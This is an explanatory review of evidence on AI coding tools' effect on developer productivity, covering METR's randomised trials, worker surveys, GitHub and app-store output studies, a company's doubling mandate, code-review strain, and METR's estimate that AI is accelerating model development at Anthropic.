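The trial ran from February to June 2025. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. The table applies the trial's percentages to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

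| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 80 |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the 95% interval for the measured time with AI runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the slowdown could have been trivial or severe. Developers believed that AI had saved them 20 minutes when it had added 19, an error of 39 minutes. The outside experts were further off, even though they knew how the trial worked and METR paid them more for accurate forecasts.

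Nobody did the same task twice, so the 119 minutes is a comparison between groups of tasks. The simplest comparison, of the average times, gives a slowdown of 34%. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long each would take without AI. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

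Here AI is 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI and 0 otherwise, and the researchers estimated α, β and δ from all 246 tasks. If two tasks have the same forecast, the one with AI allowed takes e^β times as long on average. The researchers estimated e^β at 1.19, which is where the 19% comes from.

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect match. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. The hotel's programmer might likewise be right that an agent is better at writing tests than at redesigning the database, and still overestimate how much it helps with both.

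### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so the five are only the most likely causes.

One explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of tasks they had done before. One developer, using a version control feature for the first time, thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that on specialised code that a developer personally maintains, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

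The projects were also large and old, which made them harder for AI. An agent asked to change one part of the code sometimes edited unrelated parts, and the developer then had to find and undo those edits. Much of what a developer needed to know was not written down. For example, a strange line of code might keep an older version of the program working, and an agent that removed it would introduce a bug.

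The AI's output was unreliable too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand. All the developers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings the researchers analysed, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts.

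Code can pass every test and still need this attention. A March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' changes that passed the automatic tests in a widely used benchmark. Participants in the 2025 trial had to satisfy similar reviewers.

The remaining likely cause is the developers' own optimism. They were free to stop using AI whenever it wasted their time, which should have limited the slowdown, but developers who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it. The perception gap may therefore have caused part of the slowdown.

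Some developers may have preferred working with AI even if it took longer. One said it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor. A programmer might reasonably choose 119 easy minutes over 100 tiring ones, but that preference doesn't explain why the developers thought the work had taken only 80 minutes.

### What it was like to take part

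Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, software that imitates much of a web browser, contributed 19 tasks to the trial. He did nine with AI and ten without. Two of the AI tasks took him more than four hours each. He had expected to find out why some tests ran slowly in half an hour, and to write a large number of tests in one hour. He wondered whether the researchers had been unlucky with the coin tosses. But he had also overestimated some tasks without AI and underestimated others, and he concluded that the average was more trustworthy than his impression of particular tasks.

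He was surprised by how badly the agent matched the style of the existing code, even with plenty of examples in neighbouring folders. For the repetitive tests, he refined his instructions until it could write three or four in a row correctly, but then it would go wrong again. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that was not in the official web specification, and when he objected, its reply attributed the constant to another, "combined" standard.

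Denicola enjoyed getting the agent to do as much as possible by itself, which was more fun than writing similar tests over and over, but he doesn't think it was faster. Looking back at his notes, he was not very surprised that AI had slowed him down while "subjectively feeling like a speedup". He wrote this after learning the trial's result, which may have coloured his memory, but his notes from the time record a lot of wasted effort.

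Developers can also lose time to distraction without noticing. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant called Ruby describes opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after the AI had finished. Ruby was more conscientious during the trial, and Denicola found that being recorded kept him working. Ordinary users may therefore lose more time this way than the participants did, although the recordings still showed somewhat more idle time when developers could use AI.

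### Was the trial fair to AI?

The sample had only sixteen developers, and Becker and colleagues found some of them through their own professional contacts. One method that accounted for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider confidence interval for AI's effect. That matters because the standard interval only just excludes no effect. AI slowed down about three-quarters of the developers, so some of the others probably benefited.

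The measurements hold up well. Developers reported their own times, but where the researchers could check these against the length of the screen recordings, the two methods gave slowdowns of 24% and 25%. AI slowed the developers who finished every task they had committed to by 21%. In 54 recordings, the researchers found only three cases of someone using AI on a task where it was forbidden.

The setting limits what the trial shows about other programmers, since few work mainly on huge projects they have known for five years. The researchers say that the trial doesn't show that AI fails to speed up most developers, and that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The hotel's programmer, who may have taken over the booking website from someone else last year, could well save time with the same tools.

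It is harder to tell whether the developers lacked practice. Most had used chatbots for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before. METR gave them a training session, and AI slowed those who had already used Cursor about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference to the slowdown.

One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice helps. After the paper came out, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including his tasks reduces the average gain among the experienced users to about zero, and two people are too few to show whether practice helps.

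Denicola had used agents very little, because Google, his employer, bars staff from most outside coding tools. He doubts that his inexperience explains the result, since he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. But he thinks people who use agents every day could make them more productive by writing permanent instructions for each project, which wasn't worth the trouble for nine tasks. So a short training session may teach someone to operate an agent but not to get the most out of it.

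He also worked on one task at a time and watched the agent, as people generally did in early 2025. He now expects more from running several agents at once and reviewing the work of one while the others continue. An agent's half-hour search for a file matters much less when the programmer is busy with something else. The trial was not designed to measure that way of working.

### Why the second trial could not settle the matter

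METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the new trial's data unreliable.

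The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR (2026) reports that returning developers took 18% less time with AI tools. It writes this as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts claiming that the new research shows an 18% productivity boost. METR itself treats the numbers as very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

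The main problem was a selection effect. By late 2025 more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

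Suppose the hotel's programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each without AI but only two hours each with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves no time, even if they randomly assign which of the other eight are done with AI.

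Measuring the time also became harder. Some developers worked on another task while an agent was running, so it wasn't clear how many minutes to count towards each. Some were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR believes that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. That is plausible, since the same ten people went from being slower with AI to apparently being faster. But the intervals for the first trial and for the returning developers overlap, and METR bases its belief partly on what participants said, which was a poor guide in the first trial. The developers' refusal to work without AI is stronger evidence of what they expected than a survey answer would be, because it cost them money. But it isn't evidence that they were right,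 since most participants in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down.

The new recruits had a smaller estimated gain from AI than the returning developers, even though some of their projects were smaller and newer, where the explanations for the first result would imply larger gains. The difference could easily be due to chance or to the tasks developers held back.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% by assuming that the missing people and tasks would have shown high gains, like those of the developers who benefited most. The author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess.

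### Getting faster and doing more valuable work

Employers also care about value gain, which is how much more valuable people's work as a whole becomes. Even a perfect measurement of speed gain, or how much faster people do given tasks, would leave this out. The two can differ because people choose different tasks once AI has made some tasks quick.

METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. If the engineer still spends half the day on each, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests.

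The speed gain depends on which day's tasks are counted. The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50%. The value gain normally lies somewhere between these figures, because the engineer benefits from moving to quicker work but presumably had reasons for not doing so much of it before. METR suggests one possible measure of value:

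value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

By this measure, the value of the day rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%. If pull requests had originally taken five hours and AI cut them to one, the speed gain would be 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and the value gain would be 124%. So as AI gets better at some tasks and not others, speed gains become a less reliable guide to value.

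METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time it seems to save. In METR's example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would otherwise have taken 120 hours. Added to the 36 hours of ordinary work, that makes 156 hours' worth of work in a week, or 3.9 times the speed, but the research may be hardly any better.

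The argument that the value gain lies between the two speed gains assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. If they don't, they may spend their time on the wrong tasks. The engineer who wrongly thinks that AI has halved the time for pull requests might write more pull requests, neglect the documents, and end up producing less value than before.

### What 349 technical workers said

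From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut a 100-minute task to about 33 minutes. The median reported gain in value was much smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question.

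METR asked respondents about value in three ways. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, an employer would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR expected the answers about months and fractions to agree, since someone who needs two months without AI to match one month's work with it should produce half the value in one month without it. The two sets of answers differed noticeably, so at least some respondents were probably guessing.

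There are other reasons to doubt the answers. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Knowing about the trial might have made their answers more accurate or too pessimistic.

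Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR looked at the public work of two and was confident that both were exaggerating. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

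Respondents also estimated in retrospect that their value gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times. That is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed during the same period, when AI was in fact slowing them down. The survey respondents had different jobs and may have benefited, but their own estimates don't establish that.

Still, the survey is some evidence that people were getting more from AI in 2026. Asked a question with the same wording, the median respondent reported a value gain of 2 times for March 2026, and the tools had improved a great deal. Respondents also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep the tools that month. METR gives this little weight, because the answers varied wildly and an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. The question was also hypothetical.

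Estimates based on records of agents' work, rather than programmers' memory, may also be unreliable. Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. METR (2026) cautions that the transcripts came from only seven of its technical staff in a single month, that Deng had checked the model's estimates against just 34 known cases, and that the method probably overstates the time saved. People tend to give agents the jobs that agents are good at, so the time saved on those jobs is a poor guide to how much agents would save on other work.

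### When users underestimated the tool

Programmers can also underestimate how much AI tools help them, as users seem to have done in the best-known early experiment with GitHub Copilot. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and let 45 of them, chosen at random, use Copilot. Twelve automatic tests checked each program, and the researchers paid more for finishing sooner. The researchers worked at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, so some of them were testing their own employer's product.

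Among programmers who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is 55.8% less time, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. The averages leave out the quarter of participants who didn't complete both the task and the survey, and slightly more of the group without Copilot dropped out this way.

Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35%. The paper compares this with the measured 55.8% reduction in time, but the two numbers may be on different scales. A programmer who is 35% more productive finishes a 100-minute task in 74 minutes, which is 26% less time. The measured reduction would cut the task to 44 minutes, a 126% increase in productivity. If the users meant productivity, they underestimated Copilot by much more than the paper suggests. Even if they meant that it saved them 35% of their time,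 which would make the task 65 minutes long, they underestimated it.

Peng and colleagues also showed the programmers who had worked without Copilot a one-minute video about it and asked how much it would have helped them. Their average estimate was 35%, the same as that of the programmers who had just used it for an hour. Using Copilot doesn't seem to have taught people how much time they had saved, though it did make them keener on it. Those who had tried it named a higher price at which they would still be interested, $27.25 a month compared with $16.91.

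Together with METR's first trial, this result suggests that users' estimates may have little to do with the actual effect. In both experiments, people thought AI had saved them between a fifth and about a third of their time. Measurements showed that it saved more than half their time in one experiment and added almost a fifth in the other. The perception gap may exist largely because people give a moderately optimistic answer whatever happens, though two experiments with different people and tools can't establish a general rule.

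*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also contrasts the two experiments and concludes that AI can exceed expectations on constrained, well-defined tasks, particularly for less experienced people. A simple web server is an ideal case, because a model can learn from thousands of similar programs and nobody has to fit the code into an old project. Later experiments on broader groups found smaller gains. A trial inside a company, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found that developers with AI were about 21% faster. According to Michels and colleagues, the largest peer-reviewed field experiment, in three organisations, found a gain roughly half the original Copilot figure.

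These results are no reason to assume that every survey exaggerates the benefits by 39 percentage points. METR says that surveys have tended to report larger gains than field experiments, but it also notes that most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys later, when the tools were better. METR knew of only one field study, its own, that had compared developers' estimates with measurements of their work.

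### Can programmers rely on their own experience?

Even sensible programmers can misjudge how much time AI tools save them, because they do each task only once, with the tool or without it, and have to guess how long the other way would have taken. They can easily remember the bug an agent fixed in five minutes but forget twenty short corrections to its other work. Waiting for an agent may also feel less like work than writing the code, so the time seems shorter.

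A programmer could toss a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task and log how long the task takes, but a small experiment would rarely settle the question. METR needed 246 tasks to get a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time with AI. If the programmer spent a month on 20 tasks that varied as much as METR's, and AI made no difference, a typical interval would run from about 42% less time to 72% more. That result would be consistent with AI speeding up the work a lot, slowing it down a lot, or having no effect.

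Larger effects are easier to notice. White could tell without a trial that ChatGPT had saved her time when it wrote her file converter, and a developer who gets 20 hours' work from an agent in two hours is unlikely to be wrong that it saved time. Personal experience is much weaker evidence about whether a year of daily AI use, including the failed attempts, has made someone 20% faster or 10% slower.

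Researchers can avoid some of the problems of METR's second trial by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, did this with newer models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training AI models, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its later model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

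Developers in the pilot couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI, and none had to work without it, so they had less reason to refuse to take part. But because everyone had AI, the result shows only that the newer model, Fable 5, was better at this task than the older one, Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would have been alone, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down by a fifth, the gain from Fable 5 was less than half as large. Better access to a company's data doesn't remove the difficulty either. METR's researchers saw internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they and Anthropic's own researchers could interpret much of it in several plausible ways.

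## Does more code become more useful software?

Even if an agent saves the hotel's programmer hours every week, guests gain nothing until someone has reviewed and released the extra code and the guests have a reason to use it. Studies that measure these later steps find much smaller gains than studies that measure the amount of code written.

### From commits to releases

The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues has the most detailed count. It covers public projects and compares people who adopted each tool with similar developers from a year earlier. Each match also had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding day, so that both developers were active. The table gives the estimated change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over.

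| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

The autocomplete figures are for GitHub Copilot in 2022. The agent figures are from 2025 and cover Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's own agents. The last column shows only the autonomous agents' own output, as a percentage of the developer's previous output.

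The study's best-known numbers are running totals of the commits row: about 40% for autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. The equivalent total for releases is about 30%, but it excludes autonomous agents, which can't issue a release. The paper's abstract puts the 180% and the 30% side by side. Eastwood does the same in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the business school where Demirer works, and explains only later that the 30% leaves out autonomous agents. With just autocomplete and interactive agents, commits rose by 140% and releases by about 30%, which is still a big gap.

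The 180% total adds the effect on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, who had been making about 18 commits a week, to the effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, who had been making about six. Nobody in the study went through the whole increase in three steps. The total is also an average of percentages, which gives a lot of weight to people who make few commits. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

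The 20% rise in releases also varied by tool. Claude Code's adopters issued 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and for Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, or, as the researchers suggest, its early adopters may have been more sophisticated programmers.

Some of the effect could come from people adopting tools during busy periods, so the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One was Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Its adopters were still making 23% more commits after the initial rush, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. If the whole increase were bias, a bias of that size would explain little of the effect of interactive agents but much of the 36% for autocomplete. However, field experiments with random assignment also support a gain from autocomplete, of roughly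 26%.

Two university programmes, the Mack Institute at Wharton and the Chicago AI Incubator, helped fund the work. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, supplied confidential data on who used its tools. Demirer was also one of the researchers on the 2023 Copilot experiment.

### Weak links

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. Each stage of making software combines the previous stage's output with more work, much of it human, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to include. If the hotel's agent produces ten changes a day and the programmer can properly test three, a faster agent will mostly add to the changes waiting to be tested.

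How much a faster agent helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Well above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the work that arrives at a stage and the effort added there, so extra code does little to make up for missing review.

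A simple illustration, which is not the paper's own, shows how strong that limit is. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted work, H the amount of human work and Y the output, with equal weight on each:

Y = (0.5A⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. When A and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If A rises to 2.8, the equivalent of 180% more commits, while H stays at 1, Y rises to only about 1.24. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise Y to no more than 1.26. But if A were 2.8 and people could also do 50% more of their own part, raising H to 1.5, output would rise by about 80%.

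The paper's model has five such steps in a row and puts a weight of 0.75 on the work arriving from the previous stage. If output at one stage grows by a factor of G, output at the next grows by a factor of (0.75G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times from there gives gains of about 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36% measured), 19% for pull requests (11% measured), 13% for projects (14% measured) and 9% for releases (10% measured).

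The fit is close, but it doesn't prove that human work is the bottleneck, because the researchers chose the weight and the elasticity to match those five numbers. They also call the model highly stylised. When they applied it to agents, assuming that agents also speed up only the writing of lines, it predicted a much smaller gain in pull requests than the actual one. This suggests that agents help with later stages too. If future tools do more of the reviewing and integrating, more of the gain should carry through to releases.

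Some of the drop may also come from the units used to measure output. The researchers accept that agents inflate the count of lines by writing wordy code. A team that releases software on the first of every month can put twice as many improvements into each release without releasing more often, so the number of releases would understate what customers received.

### New apps without new users

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, where they could count users as well as products. New iPhone apps numbered between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in the two years to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser went from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google's Android store recovered from a long decline, rising from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

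The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total stayed flat or fell in all three of the larger stores. Most of the additional apps reached almost nobody. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

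The new apps may be worse, since people can now publish ideas that were not worth building before. Or they may be just as good as the old ones but competing for the same amount of attention, because people don't have more time for apps. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't show which apps people wrote with AI, because they only compare whole stores before and after.

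### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and most of the researchers were at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The developers used Cursor and then mainly Claude Code, with no limit on spending.

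Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By that method, AI raised output by about 46%. Much of the remaining increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. AI might have caused this too, through better models or automatic reviewers, or the cause might have been something else, so the researchers put AI's effect on the company somewhere between 46% and 109%.

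Even the lower figure is uncertain. The company didn't assign the tools at random, and two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and his colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this can give people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers shipped more new features and even more bug fixes. Without records of the bugs, the researchers can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced.

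The gain was 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. That fits METR's first trial, where AI slowed down people working on large, old projects. The hotel would probably benefit more if its booking website is new than if it contains fifteen years of other developers' workarounds.

Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same months, the number of pull requests rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so each one cost more than ten times as much in AI fees.

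### Who reads the code?

The company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on about 21%, down from about 39%. Automatic reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the total number of changes grew, so there may still have been more mistakes. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Developers also reverse only changes whose faults they notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The data support He and colleagues' conclusion that quality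 did not drop suddenly, but no stronger claim.

Reviewers elsewhere are under strain too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public projects from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI were closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would most want to check newcomers' work.

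Many companies use AI to review code as well as write it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But those who used AI for review still had too much to read, and the interviews suggest that this is often why people start using it.

### Can other people maintain it?

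Code that works today can still be expensive if nobody can change it next year. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change. They recruited 151 volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned each member of a second group one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI.

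This is good evidence against the fear that AI-assisted code is unusually hard to take over. It covers only one handover of a small program, though, and the researchers ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. People who accept thousands of lines from an agent may understand their own program much less than people who used a chatbot for parts of it. Several of the researchers work for companies with an interest in the subject, including CodeScene, which sells the quality measure they used. In an earlier study of open-source projects, which He and colleagues cite, adopting Cursor increased speed in the short term and code complexity in the long term. More complex code is usually harder to maintain.

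*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used logs from programmers' editors to compare 400 users of JetBrains' AI assistant with 400 people who never used it, from October 2022 to October 2024. The number of characters the AI users typed rose by about 587 a month, compared with 75 for the others. Their deletions also rose faster, by 102 a month compared with about 8. So a count of code written includes a good deal that its author soon deleted.

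The comparison is a weak test of the assistant's effects. The researchers chose AI users who had used the assistant every month from April to October 2024, so they were certain to be active at the end of the study. The others only had to show some activity in the first and last months, and they could have been using ChatGPT in another window. JetBrains sells the assistant, supplied the data and employs several of the researchers.

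### Why one estimate is only 3.6%

Daniotti et al. (2026), in the journal *Science*, report only a small gain. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million commits. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of American developers' functions. When they compared the same developers' output in different quarters, they found that an increase from no AI-written functions to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits.

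The 3.6% is therefore the effect of handing only some of the work to AI. If commits rose in proportion to AI use, a developer who went from no AI to having it write every function would make about 12% more commits. That is still well below the 36% in the GitHub study, even though both studies cover the period before agents. One likely reason is that the program sometimes mistakes human code for AI code and vice versa, which blurs the difference between heavy and light users. Correcting for this raises the estimate substantially. The 3.6% gain came entirely from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Beginners used AI more but showed no clear benefit.

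The researchers work at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna and at European universities, not for companies that sell coding tools. They multiply the 3.6% rise in commits by US spending on coding labour and estimate that it would be worth between $23 billion and $38 billion a year in the United States. This assumes that 3.6% more commits means 3.6% more value. The true figure could be much lower if gains shrink before they reach users, as they did in the GitHub study, although correcting the underestimate of AI's effect on commits would raise it.

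### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The largest effect on a finished product comes from Anthropic, whose product is AI. METR's November 2026 assessment measures how fast a combined index of benchmark scores has risen from one Anthropic model to the next, not how much code the company writes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

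Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace doubled, and it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

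The comparison covers two periods at one company and doesn't include a similar company working without AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Most of the tasks have clear right answers, so a model could improve twice as fast on them but more slowly at the kind of judgement a business needs. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

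METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little human help. The weak-link model is a reason for caution, because a step that is fast enough today can become the bottleneck once the others speed up. But if people had been a strict bottleneck at Anthropic so far, its models should not have been improving at anything like twice the old rate.

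Counting Anthropic's code would be a poor way to measure AI's effect on its researchers' productivity. In a post on LessWrong, Thomas Kwa of METR considers what Anthropic's growing output of code might imply about that productivity if other work is the bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every hour of coding required an hour of other work that AI can't speed up, then reducing coding time to zero would at most double their output, because they could spend the whole day on the other work. If their output of useful code more than doubled, that would mean coding doesn't always require an equal amount of other work.

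Anthropic's circumstances are also about as favourable as any company's. Its staff are experts in the tools, can use new models before anyone else, and have enormous computing power for experiments that a program can score automatically. The hotel has one programmer, who can't find out from guests within an hour whether a change has helped.

### How the results can all be true

Suppose an agent helps the hotel's programmer go from 40 commits a month to 80 and from eight pull requests to thirteen. The programmer still releases a new version of the website on the first of each month, now with more changes in it, and the same number of guests book rooms. A study of commits would show that they doubled, while one that counted releases would find no change. The app-store figures would not include the website. A trial like METR's would instead measure whether each correction took less time than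 without the agent.

The tools and the people also differ. Daniotti et al. studied tools from 2024 and earlier, while the company that ordered a doubling had Claude Code with some of the best models of early 2026. The company's heaviest users of the tool roughly tripled their output and its light users gained nothing, so two accurate studies of the same office could get very different results depending on which users they included.

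The studies seem to disagree about whether better models or practice matter more. Demirer et al. found that the gains of early Claude Code adopters rose sharply after a new model came out in November 2025, and they credit better models more than practice. He et al. found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after new models appeared. That comparison with non-users was weak, because hardly anyone at the company was still working without AI by then. The hotel could wait for a better model if models matter more, but would lose valuable practice by waiting if they don't.

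People who expect more from AI can fairly reply to the disappointing figures for releases and downloads that the benefits may be delayed or hard to see. The company, for example, needed ten months to approach its target. Economists made the same complaint about computers in the 1980s, when Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came later, once companies had reorganised their work.

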